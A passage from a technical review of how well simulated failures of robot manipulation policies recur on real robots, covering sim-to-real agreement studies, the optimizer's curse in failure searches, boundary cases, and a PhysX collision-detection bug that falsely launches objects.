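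The kind of task explains some of the rest. MolmoAct2 never succeeded, in simulation or on the robot, at putting four objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. The 18 layouts for these tasks account for more than half of its recurrences, which a developer could have predicted without looking at the layouts. Using a separate failure rate for each combination of policy and task raises the expected share to about 78%. The simulated outcomes for particular layouts and objects therefore account for only about 12 of the 25 points. Chance would not easily produce a 12-point difference, so the twin does contain some information about individual scenarios.

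The evidence for any single policy is weak. For GR00T N1.7, 85% of simulated failures recurred on the robot, compared with an overall failure rate of 76%, and chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The agent's 86% is based on only seven simulated failures, and its 95% interval runs from 49% to 97%.

Simulation also showed a smaller share of the stronger policies' failures. It showed 89% of MolmoAct2's real failures, but only 16 of 37 (43%) for the agent and Galaxea 0.5 together. This matters because a search is most useful for a strong policy, whose failures are hard to find by ordinary testing. Even a thorough search in this twin might never find some of the ways the agent fails on the robot. For instance, five of the agent's 16 real failures involved knocking the bin, which was lighter than its simulated copy.

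None of these figures predicts how often failures found by a search would recur on the robot, because the layouts were not chosen by a search. An optimizer would select the scenarios with the worst scores, including any that score low because of a simulator error.

Hickok's other comparison covers 906 episodes run by separately trained versions of GR00T N1.6. Overall agreement was 66%, but it ranged from 81% for putting a single object in a bin to 49% for placing one object next to another. For the placing task, the two success rates alone would produce 51% agreement by chance. Simulation could therefore indicate that this task was harder than the bin task, but not which of its episodes would fail.

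The types of failure were also similar overall. With familiar objects, most failures were bad placements (62% in simulation and 69% on the robot). With new kinds of object, most were bad grasps or choices of the wrong object (93% in simulation and 74% on the robot). But in the 144 episodes where both the simulated and real versions failed at a placement or pushing task, the type of failure matched only 47% of the time (κ = 0.17).

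### Agreement in a new setup

A simulator that agrees with one robot may not agree with another. Li and colleagues introduced MMRV together with SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two widely used robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. They replayed recorded robot actions in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. To make the images more realistic, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and took the objects' textures from real images. Over about 1,500 episodes, the success rates of several open-source policies in SIMPLER correlated strongly with their real success rates.

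Two years later, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulated benchmarks, VLA-Arena and REALM, with 1,115 new real runs. Five newer VLAs attempted nine tabletop tasks on the DROID robot setup. The testers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled, and ran each policy five times on the real robot and 20 times in simulation for each task and kind of change.

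The study also measured which kinds of change reduce success the most. For each policy, it scaled the drops so that the least harmful kind of change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The last four columns show these scores averaged over the policies.

| | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |
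| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Real robot | | | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

SIMPLER had the weakest agreement of the three by every ranking measure. The policies, tasks and robot all differed from those in the original SIMPLER result, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume SIMPLER's original accuracy will hold on another setup. Averages also hide large differences within one simulator. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed, but its Spearman correlation was zero when the appearance changed. With only five policies, a couple of swaps in the ranking can change these values a lot.

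For a scenario search, the last four columns matter more than the ranking measures. New objects hurt performance most on the real robot, but in VLA-Arena they hurt it much less than layout changes did, so a search there would probably return mostly difficult layouts. A search in SIMPLER might return many failures caused by appearance changes, which hurt performance least on the real robot. On this evidence, REALM would be the safest of the three to search, because new objects and layout changes ranked in the same order there as on the real robot.

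Agreement depends on how the developer prepares the policies as well as on the simulator. Training the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best results. With 20, simulation was worse at showing which changes were harmful than with no extra training, possibly because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and reacted less to changes. A developer who retrains a policy in the simulator should therefore measure agreement again before searching for failures.

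For humanoid robots, the evidence is still limited to rankings. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to open a fridge, carry a cup and handle boxes from a conveyor. Each policy made 20 simulated attempts and ten real ones per task. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, with average success rates of 76.7%, 53.3% and 50.0% in simulation and 70.0%, 53.3% and 46.7% on the robot. But second and third place differed by only two successes in 30 real attempts, and those two policies swapped places in the cup task.

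These trials cannot show whether any particular simulated failure recurs on the real robot. Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for simulation and hardware, and the simulated scenes only approximated the real ones. To succeed in the conveyor task, the simulated robot had to put three boxes on a desk, but the real one only had to pick up a box.

*DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026) compares where two-armed robot policies fail in simulation and on the robot. It divides each task into stages and measures what share of the runs that reach a stage pass it. In one task, the arms hold a maze together and tilt it to roll a ball to a goal. All three policies usually managed the grip both in simulation and on the robot, and guiding the ball was the hardest stage in both. In another task, one arm passes a cube to the other. Picking up the cube was the hardest stage for all three policies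 in simulation and for two of them on the robot. The third, π0.5, picked it up more reliably on the robot than in simulation, and completed the task in 40% of real attempts, against 13% in simulation. The real figures are rough because each policy had only 15 real attempts per task, but simulation was evidently better at identifying the hardest stage than at predicting the success rate.

These results may not hold elsewhere, so a team needs to run paired trials with its own policy, robot and tasks before it starts a search. The trials need not take long for short tabletop tasks. In Hickok's study, the median real run took between 38 and 59 seconds for the four VLAs, so 45 layouts would take roughly an hour of robot time per policy, plus the time to arrange the objects and score the results.

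## Why search tends to return failures that do not recur

Agreement between simulation and hardware on ordinary layouts is a poor guide to whether they will agree on the scenarios a search returns. A search returns the worst of perhaps thousands of scenarios, and these are more likely than the rest to have had bad results because of something that will be absent on the robot.

Roboticists met this problem earlier, when they used simulators to find good controllers. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) points out that engineers know the limits of their simulation tools and avoid relying on what is badly modelled. An optimization algorithm does not avoid badly modelled behaviour that improves the score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the result "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warns that a controller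 tuned in a slightly faulty simulator can damage the real robot. A failure search has the same bias, although it looks for low scores instead of high ones.

A candidate failure may not recur for any of three reasons, each of which needs its own check: the policy failed by chance in the simulated runs, the simulator is wrong about that scenario, or the scenario is so close to a passing one that the physical setup does not reproduce it.

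### Bad luck in the simulated runs

If a policy fails a scenario with probability p, the chance of at least k failures in n runs is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}

If 1,000 scenarios each have a true failure rate of 10% and each is run 10 times, one or two of them will typically fail five or more times, since the chance of this in any given scenario is 0.16%. A search would return those scenarios with apparent failure rates of 50% or more, although they are no harder than the others. Even if the simulator were perfect, they would fail only about 10% of the time on the robot.

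Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with showing that estimates are biased upward for options that someone selected because of those estimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. If Ŝ_i is the estimated success rate of scenario i, then

E[min_i Ŝ_i] ≤ min_i E[Ŝ_i]

so the lowest estimate is, on average, at or below the lowest true rate in simulation. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note for online experiments that the bias grows with the noise in the estimates and with the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

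The noise is greatest when a search runs each scenario only once. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 scenarios are hard and fail 60% of the time, while the rest fail 10% of the time. Running each scenario once produces about 105 failures, only six of them from hard scenarios. If the search instead runs each scenario ten times and keeps those that fail at least five times, it returns about ten scenarios, eight of them hard.

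Both the policy's random draws and the test software contribute to this variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several commonly used simulators do not reproduce runs exactly, partly because they run processes concurrently. Estimates of how often this matters vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially inconsistent. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure.

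To check whether a failure was bad luck, a tester can rerun each returned scenario with fresh random seeds and estimate its failure rate from the new runs alone. Including the old runs would keep part of the bias. Reusing the original seeds would not show whether the failure was bad luck, because the same unlucky draws may repeat.

### Errors in the simulator

Let R(x) be the policy's real success rate in scenario x and e(x) the simulator's error there. The simulated success rate is then

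S(x) = R(x) + e(x)

A search that minimizes S(x) = R(x) + e(x) can get a low value from a low R(x), a large negative e(x), or some of each, so it will tend to return scenarios with both. Rerunning a scenario with new seeds does not remove e(x), because the error is part of the scenario. If the simulated can is too slippery, it is too slippery with every seed, and 100 new runs will only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's incorrect failure rate.

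Under simple assumptions, it is possible to calculate how much of a simulated drop to expect on the robot. Let R vary across scenarios as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_R², and let e be independent of R and normal with mean zero and variance σ_e². Then S has variance σ_R² + σ_e², and its covariance with R is σ_R². For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

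E[R | S] = μ + k(S − μ), where k = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_e²)

The *shrinkage factor* k is the share of the simulated drop in success rate that is expected to appear on the robot. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on average, and simulator errors and real differences between scenarios each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then k is 0.5. If a search returns a scenario with 40% simulated success, the expected real success rate is 60%, because half of the 40-point drop is expected to be error. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, k falls to 0.2 and the expected real rate is 72%.

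In this model, k equals the square of the correlation between simulated and real success across scenarios, so even a correlation of 0.7 leaves only about half the drop. The high correlations reported in simulator validations are usually across policies rather than scenarios, so they can't be used to calculate k.

If k is the same everywhere, shrinkage reduces the expected drops but leaves the candidates in the same order. However, a simulator may model rigid objects well (say k = 0.8) and soft packaging badly (k = 0.2). A rigid-object scenario with 40% simulated success then has an expected real success rate of 48%, and a soft-packaging scenario with 20% has one of 68%. The rigid-object scenario is therefore the better one to test on the robot first, even though its simulated success rate is higher.

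The normal model can be too optimistic, because some simulator errors are rare and extreme. Suppose that out of 100,000 scenarios, 100 trigger a bug that makes every simulated run fail, 1,000 are truly hard and fail 80% of the time, and the rest fail 5% of the time. Running each scenario once gives about 5,845 failures, and the bug causes 1.7% of them. But a search that returns the 100 scenarios with the highest simulated failure rates will return only the ones that trigger the bug.

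Detecting an error of this type requires evidence beyond the simulator's ordinary output, such as a record of its contact forces, a run in another simulator or a trial on the robot. A search can also avoid these errors. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes the *transferability approach*, which uses a few robot trials to learn where the simulator is accurate and searches only there. It needed about 10 trials for a walking four-legged robot and 25 for a six-legged one with a damaged leg. If a search for failures used this approach to avoid soft packaging, it would miss the real failures that soft packaging causes.

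### Evidence from optimized and random failures

If this account is right, failures found by search should include a larger share of simulator artifacts than random failures do. A brief literature search found no study that compares the two shares in the same robot simulator. Among random failures, Zhou and colleagues found contact artifacts in 40 of one policy's 44 failures on five container tasks and in 12 of its 146 failures on 45 other tasks. Running their detector on failures found by searching the same tasks would allow the comparison.

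The closest evidence from simulation comes from driving. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. Of the failures in the simple simulator, only 6.5% for one driving system and 9.3% for another also occurred in the detailed one. By these figures, false alarms (failures only in the simple simulator) outnumbered missed failures (failures only in the detailed one), but the paper's text states the opposite. If the paper swapped the two categories by mistake, the correct shares would be 11.3% and 25.4%, which are still low.

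Sorokin and colleagues then ran six searches in the simple simulator for a scenario where another car cuts in. Each ran about 600 tests, and none found a failure that held up in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about 320 tests. So optimizing against the wrong simulator can waste an entire search. But the 592 scenarios mixed random and optimized ones, and the failures were checked in a detailed simulator rather than on a real car.

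In an older experiment, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016) altered images so that a classifier mislabelled them, then printed and photographed them. One method changed every pixel in a single step. Another took 20 smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time, and a third did the same but aimed for the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. No pixel changed by more than 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of these errors that disappeared in the photographs.

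| Method | Randomly chosen images | Images chosen for a confident digital error |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Fewer errors survived when the optimization was more elaborate. For both iterative methods, survival was even less likely among images selected because the classifier was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these methods produce high confidence through subtle pixel patterns that a camera does not preserve. A classifier is much simpler than a robot policy, but Stocco and colleagues saw a similar difference on their small car, where adversarial examples transferred worse than ordinary image corruptions.

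This may also help explain why the failures in the rover experiment recurred so often. Sohail and colleagues scored patches on recorded images and ran them in the simulator only after the search had finished. Errors in the simulated physics therefore did not influence the search, although they could still affect which patches counted as failures. The team also ran an unguided search, whose patches made the simulated rover leave the track less often (a median of 54%, against 70% for the guided search). They tested only the guided search's patches on the real rover.

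### Failures close to a boundary

A failure can also disappear when both the simulator and the estimate are accurate. Suppose that the policy drops the can whenever it stands to the left of a certain line on the table, and never otherwise. The candidate places the can a distance d to the left of that line. A person setting up the scene misses the intended position by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The failure recurs unless the error moves the can across the line, so

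P(recurs) = P(error < d) = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If s is 3 mm, a candidate exactly on the line recurs 50% of the time, one that is 2 mm inside the failing region recurs about 75% of the time, and one that is 10 mm inside recurs over 99% of the time.

The formula assumes a wide failing region. If the region is a strip 4 mm across, a can aimed at its middle will land inside only about half the time. The simulated line may also be in the wrong place. If its offset from the real line has a standard deviation b, the probability becomes Φ(d/√(s² + b²)). With b at 4 mm and s at 3 mm, the 2 mm candidate recurs 66% of the time and the 10 mm candidate 98%. The offset is the same in every run, so repeating the trial does not average it out as it does placement error.

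Some searches produce boundary cases by design. A *minimal-perturbation search* looks for the smallest change to a passing scenario that makes the policy fail. The result lies on the boundary of the failing region, because a smaller change would be enough to reach that region if the result were any deeper inside it. Several methods partly pursue this goal. Sohail and colleagues rewarded patches that altered few pixels, and Goel and colleagues sought failures through small changes in shape. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) evaluates its search partly by how subtle the failure-causing image changes are. Subtle changes are worth finding because they are easy to overlook, but they are also the hardest to preserve in a physical setup.

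The track tests by Fremont and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. The two simulated failures exceeded the safety limit by only 0.27 and 0.59 metres, and they recurred in two and three of four track runs, respectively. Over the first scenario's four runs, the closest distance between car and pedestrian had a standard deviation of about 2 metres. With that spread, the formula predicts recurrence 55% and 62% of the time. These predictions fit the results, but four runs per scenario are too few for a strong test.

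These margins measure distance in the outcome, which can mislead. In simulation, one of the three "marginal" scenarios kept the car 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than one of the two scenarios the team classed as robustly safe (5.45 metres). The team called it marginal because scenarios with similar settings had failed, and it was the only one of the five that produced an unsafe run on the track. In this case, the results of neighbouring scenarios predicted the unsafe run better than the scenario's own margin did.

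### ROBOGATE's search for the boundary

A *boundary-seeking search* concentrates its tests where success turns into failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) applies one to a simulated pick-and-place task with a scripted controller. Each scenario sets eight parameters: friction, mass, centre of mass, object size, joint-position noise, number of obstacles, object shape, and placement.

In the first stage, a Franka Panda arm attempts 10,000 scenarios spread evenly over the range of each parameter. The program then divides each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and keeps the bins in which the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage runs another 10,000 scenarios within the kept ranges, 30% of them with heavy, slippery objects, for which the success rate changes fastest. The success rate rose from 33.3% in the first stage to 63.9% in the second.

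Kim then fitted a logistic curve to the results. The friction f at which the arm should succeed half the time with an object of mass m (in kilograms) is

f*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The equation gives a friction coefficient of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object, 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The paper's text lists 0.62 for the 1 kg object instead.

A failure from the second stage would be a poor candidate for a robot trial because each scenario ran only once, so any single failure may be bad luck. Even in the simulator, a recorded failure would recur only 36% of the time if every second-stage scenario had the same 36% chance of failing, and every time if the settings fully determined the outcome. Kim reports that runs vary even with identical physical parameters, so the true figure is somewhere in between. The scenarios are also near the boundary, where a small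 error in friction or mass can change the result.

Moving deeper into the failing region helps, but only gradually if the tester changes just one parameter. For a 0.5 kg object, the fitted curve gives failure rates of 55% at a friction of 0.50, 69% at 0.30 and 80% at 0.10. The curve is shallow because it averages over the other six parameters, so a scenario with very low friction can still be close to success if the object is an easy size to grip. A tester should therefore measure the distance to the boundary across all the parameters together, with each divided by its setup error.

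All these results come from simulation. Kim plans 500 runs on a real Franka Panda, in both safe and dangerous settings, to test whether the boundary equation holds there exactly or only in its general shape.

### Testing a candidate's neighbourhood

With eight parameters and a policy that behaves irregularly, nobody can simply read d off a chart. A *neighbourhood test* avoids the need to know it. The tester first measures the setup error, for example by placing the can ten times in the usual way and recording where it ends up. The tester then simulates the candidate many times, each time moving the can by a random error δ of that size and using a fresh seed. The share of failures estimates

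q(x) = E[p_sim(x + δ)]

which is the recurrence rate to expect on the robot if the simulator is accurate. If 38 of 50 varied runs fail, the estimate is 76%, give or take about 12 points. Since every run has a new seed, the same 50 runs also expose a candidate that the search returned through bad luck.

Researchers have used similar sampling for other purposes. To test whether policies can recover from failures, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) restores a recorded failure in simulation and moves each loose object by up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) checks language model failures by writing 20 variations of each prompt and sampling each variation 100 times. The failure rates dropped only slightly, so those failures did not depend much on the exact wording. For a robot, the variations should match the measured setup error. If a person can reproduce a scene to within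 3 mm, a 2 cm shift would be too harsh a test.

A neighbourhood test does not expose simulator error. When Zhou and colleagues placed the simulated can at 300 slightly different positions in its basket, the simulator ejected it in 91% of cases, so the failure looks reliable by this test.

The simplest way to favour the interior of a failing region is to rank a search's candidates by q(x) instead of by their original scores. The search can also maximize q(x) directly, but this requires more simulated runs per scenario. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) takes the direct approach with images and 3D objects. It optimizes each one over a range of transformations, and the resulting examples still mislead a classifier under such transformations.

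### What boundary cases are good for

Boundary cases can still be valuable because they show where a policy starts to fail. A scenario deep in the failing region shows that very slippery objects cause failures, but not how much friction is enough. Two scenarios 2 mm apart, one passing and one failing, locate a limit far more precisely. Kim turns the fitted results into operating rules, such as keeping friction above 0.49. Adding the second-stage runs also improved Kim's failure predictions. The chance that the model gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one rose from 75.4% to 78.0%, though the improved model also had twice as much data.

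A map of this kind predicts a boundary, so it needs a different physical test from a single candidate. The tester would run a series of scenarios that crosses the predicted boundary, with several trials at each point, and find where the real failure rate passes 50%. A scenario on the boundary that fails in half its trials confirms the prediction, whereas the same result would count against a prediction that the scenario fails reliably.

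## Checking whether the physics engine caused the failure

More simulated runs will not expose a failure that the physics engine causes, so the developer has to examine what the engine computed during the run. Zhou and colleagues did this for the can that flew out of its basket in Place Can Basket. They used their tool SimuGuard, which looks for similar events in five benchmarks, to trace the event to a single number in the engine's code.

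### How an engine keeps objects apart

At every physics step, the engine finds the bodies that touch or overlap, then computes forces to separate them. To find these bodies, it first discards pairs that are clearly far apart. It then runs the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi (GJK) algorithm on many of the remaining pairs. GJK finds the closest points of two convex shapes, meaning shapes without hollows. A basket has a hollow, so developers build it from convex pieces. One of RoboTwin's baskets has 54 pieces, and one of its cans has 22.

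For each pair of bodies it checks, the engine computes the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. Slight overlaps are normal because simulated bodies move in small jumps, so a can falling onto a table may end a step slightly inside it. Engines differ in how quickly they push the can back out.

MuJoCo, the engine behind the LIBERO and RoboCasa benchmarks, treats a contact roughly like a spring with a damper. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the acceleration that a contact aims for as

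a = −bv − kr

where r is the distance between the bodies, v is the rate at which it changes, and b and k set the damping and stiffness. When r is negative, the second term pushes the bodies apart, and the overlap disappears over several steps.

PhysX, the engine behind RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboLab, tries to remove the whole overlap in one step. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, the engine adds a separation speed of about

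βd/Δt

where d is the depth of the overlap, Δt is the length of a step, and β is a factor between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and RoboTwin's 4-millisecond step, an overlap of 0.1 mm adds 0.025 m/s, which nobody would notice, but an overlap of 21.5 mm adds 5.4 m/s. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has an entry titled "Overlapping objects explode", which recommends a cap on the separation speed.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their test of 300 can positions, nearly all of which overlap the basket, in MuJoCo. The can flew out in 5% of cases, compared with 91% in PhysX, and the median exit speed was 0.56 m/s instead of 8.77 m/s. The settings matter as much as the choice of engine. The can flew out in 42% of cases in MuJoCo when the team made contacts respond faster, and in none in PhysX when they capped the separation speed at 0.1 m/s.

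Gradual correction causes errors of its own. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a soft contact supports an object's weight only after the object has sunk in a little. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) mentions unphysical behaviour in MuJoCo when objects slip. *Physical AI* warns that in tight insertion or stacking, a soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. Gradual correction can therefore hide failures that the robot would have, whereas one-step correction can create false ones.

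### A false overlap of two centimetres

When the can shot out of the basket, PhysX's contact data placed it deep inside the basket wall. Across 99 such events in the task, the median overlap in the contact data was 21.5 mm, but the can moved less than 1 mm in the step when the overlap appeared. In the 35 runs that Zhou and colleagues traced, the median gap between the two supposedly overlapping pieces was 15 mm.

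The error came from GJK. The algorithm connects points from the two shapes into triangles, which it uses to close in on the shortest distance. It discards any triangle so thin that it is practically a line, because calculations with such a triangle are unreliable. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, PhysX 5.3.1 does this when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm fails it, and the small pieces of a thin basket wall produce triangles of about this size.

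GJK discards a good triangle, stops early, and returns the wrong closest points. PhysX then picks a face on the wrong side of a piece and treats the gap between the pieces, plus the thickness of that piece, as the depth of an overlap. The solver removes this imaginary overlap in one step, which launches the can.

PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, so a right triangle with two equal sides fails the test only if those sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions into PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. With the old threshold, the code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced, 16 of which were between stacked bowls. With the new threshold, it returned none of them, and the depths of four real overlaps did not change. SAPIEN 3.0.3, a release of the simulator that RoboTwin uses, still contains PhysX 5.3.1, so other developers may encounter the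 same fault.

### Recording the run and flagging unexplained motion

An ordinary video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch takes 4 milliseconds and falls between two camera frames. SimuGuard records every physics step, including the motor commands, the position and velocity of each body, and the force and depth of each contact. A team that builds its own recorder may have to get contact depth directly from the engine. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the contact sensor in Isaac Lab, a widely used robot-learning framework, provides force, duration and an average contact point but no measure of contact quality. Recording with SimuGuard adds 23% to the running time on LIBERO and 3% to 7% on RoboDojo, and it did not change the motion of any object that SimuGuard's team checked.

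The program then flags motion that starts at a contact. Within 40 milliseconds after touching something, the object must be moving faster than 0.5 m/s and its velocity must change by at least 0.35 m/s in a single physics step. It must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards, and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

Two further checks remove ordinary explanations:

- **Gravity.** An object that drops by a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. SimuGuard keeps the flag only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times this value. After a 10 cm drop, for example, the object would have to exceed 2.1 m/s.
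- **The robot.** If the arm shoves a basket with bread inside, the bread moves fast for a good reason. SimuGuard keeps the flag only if the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever the robot was pushing it with.

A team without such a tool could start by flagging runs based on top speed alone. On RoboLab, this rule found 65% of the real artifacts, while SimuGuard found 84% when flagging the same share of runs.

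### Replaying the run from its first step

A flag shows that an artifact occurred, but not that it caused the failure. To test whether it did, the tester replays the recorded motor commands without the policy and with the artifact suppressed.

In PhysX, restoring the positions and velocities from just before the artifact to save time does not exactly reproduce the original run. The engine also keeps data from earlier steps, such as the points that GJK last used for each pair of pieces, and it cannot restore this data exactly. Runs that Zhou and colleagues restarted this way in SAPIEN drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. Restarting can also remove the artifact. In the can example, the false contact depended on data that GJK had stored five steps earlier. When the team overwrote the can's position with the same value just before the false contact, the engine cleared its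 stored data and the artifact disappeared in six of nine runs.

SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene and applies every recorded command from the first step. All 96 RoboTwin failures replayed for this check matched their recordings exactly. MuJoCo starts each step's calculation from the previous step's contact forces, so its replays also need those starting values. All 400 LIBERO replays matched when SimuGuard restored the recorded values, but none of 33 matched without them. The success check may also need extra data. RoboTwin's check uses the gripper opening that the policy commanded, and without this value only 7 of 12 replays of a bowl-stacking task gave the original outcome.

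### Changing one setting

Next, the tester repeats the replay with one setting changed. Zhou and colleagues made each change 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so everything earlier in the replay stayed identical. The table shows the results for Place Can Basket with LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions. The *contact offset* in the second row controls how close two shapes must be before PhysX starts generating contacts between them, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. The speeds are medians over all 37 runs with an artifact, including 16 successful runs.

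| Change | Failures that passed | Peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Contact offset cut from 10 mm to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

Most failed runs passed when repeated with a heavier can, although the can still flew at nearly 4 m/s. A pass alone therefore does not identify the cause, and the tester also has to check that the violent motion has gone. The timing of the change also matters. When the team capped the speed from the first step, the task's only two failures without an artifact also passed, because the cap affected every earlier contact too.

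Letting the policy take over again shortly before the artifact is also a weak test, because the policy can choose slightly different actions. That alone turned 10 of the 21 failures into successes with the physics unchanged.

For their final counts, Zhou and colleagues made a narrower change, capping the separation speed only for the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. The same cap did not change the outcome of any of the 133 runs without an artifact, so a changed outcome when an artifact is present is good evidence that the artifact mattered.

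### Reviewing the flags

A person should watch each flagged run before the team discards it. In Place Can Basket, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, and judged none of 20 difficult comparison clips implausible. But with the same thresholds on other benchmarks, only 26% of the flagged runs on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo contained a real artifact. Many of the false flags on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid across the table. A team that discarded every flagged failure on RoboLab would lose mostly genuine failures.

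Contact depth can help a reviewer decide which flags to check first. On RoboDojo, 24 of the 38 checked flags with contacts at least 3 mm deep were real artifacts, compared with 8 of the 62 with shallower contacts. Missed artifacts seem to be rare, since a reviewer found only one among 200 unflagged runs from the two benchmarks.

### How many outcomes the artifacts changed

LingBot-VA had artifacts in 40 of its 44 failures on five container tasks, and 21 of those 40 passed on replay with the brief cap. The other 19 may have been the policy's own failures, but replay cannot confirm this because the policy chose its later actions after the object had flown away, and those actions may not work if the object stays put.

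The correction also turns some successes into failures. Of the 19 successful runs on the container tasks that contained an artifact, 10 failed on replay. LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks therefore rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%. A run with an artifact can succeed by luck, because a can that the engine throws out sometimes lands back in the basket. A search that keeps only failures would miss these lucky successes, some of which may hide a real weakness.

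RoboTwin's scripted controller, which is given the exact location of every object, failed in the same way. It failed on 22 scenes of Place Can Basket, and 16 of these failures contained an artifact. Thirteen of those 16 scenes passed when the team capped the separation speed. Running a script like this on a candidate is an easy extra check. If the script places the object correctly and still fails, a weakness in the learned policy is probably not the cause.

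Zhou and colleagues also repaired the engine by changing only the GJK threshold. The new threshold slightly alters ordinary contacts too, including those during a grasp, so the old motor commands no longer fit. When the team replayed them in the repaired engine, 27 of 197 unflagged successful runs failed. They therefore ran the policies afresh. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on the container tasks, compared with 89 in the original engine, and runs with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. HyVLA, a VLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes in 300 runs. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed, with 719 successes in 780 runs compared with 721 before.

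Leaving the speed cap on for whole runs is not a good substitute for the repair. It lowered LingBot-VA's success rate on Place Object Basket from 90% to 50%.

### Comparing the repaired engine with a real robot

If the repair makes the simulator more realistic, simulated results should agree better with real ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five models. Each model made 100 attempts at the container tasks in each engine and 30 attempts on a real two-armed robot, ten at each of three tasks.

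| Model | Original engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

The Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings rose from 0.40 in the original engine to 0.97 in the repaired one. Most of the gain comes from HyVLA, which ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. But LingBot-VLA beat HyVLA by only one success both in the repaired engine and on the robot. Adding HyVLA's other 200 runs to its total would reverse their order in simulation and lower the correlation to about 0.87. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, and the team retrained each model on real demonstrations before testing it.

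On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts did not change the ranking. The correlation between simulated and real success rates for eight models was 0.81 both before and after the correction. Most of these models failed so often that an artifact rarely changed the outcome.

Both comparisons concern rankings. Zhou and colleagues did not recreate individual failures on the robot, so it is unknown how much such an audit would raise the reproduction rate of the candidates that pass it.

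### Other errors in the same benchmarks

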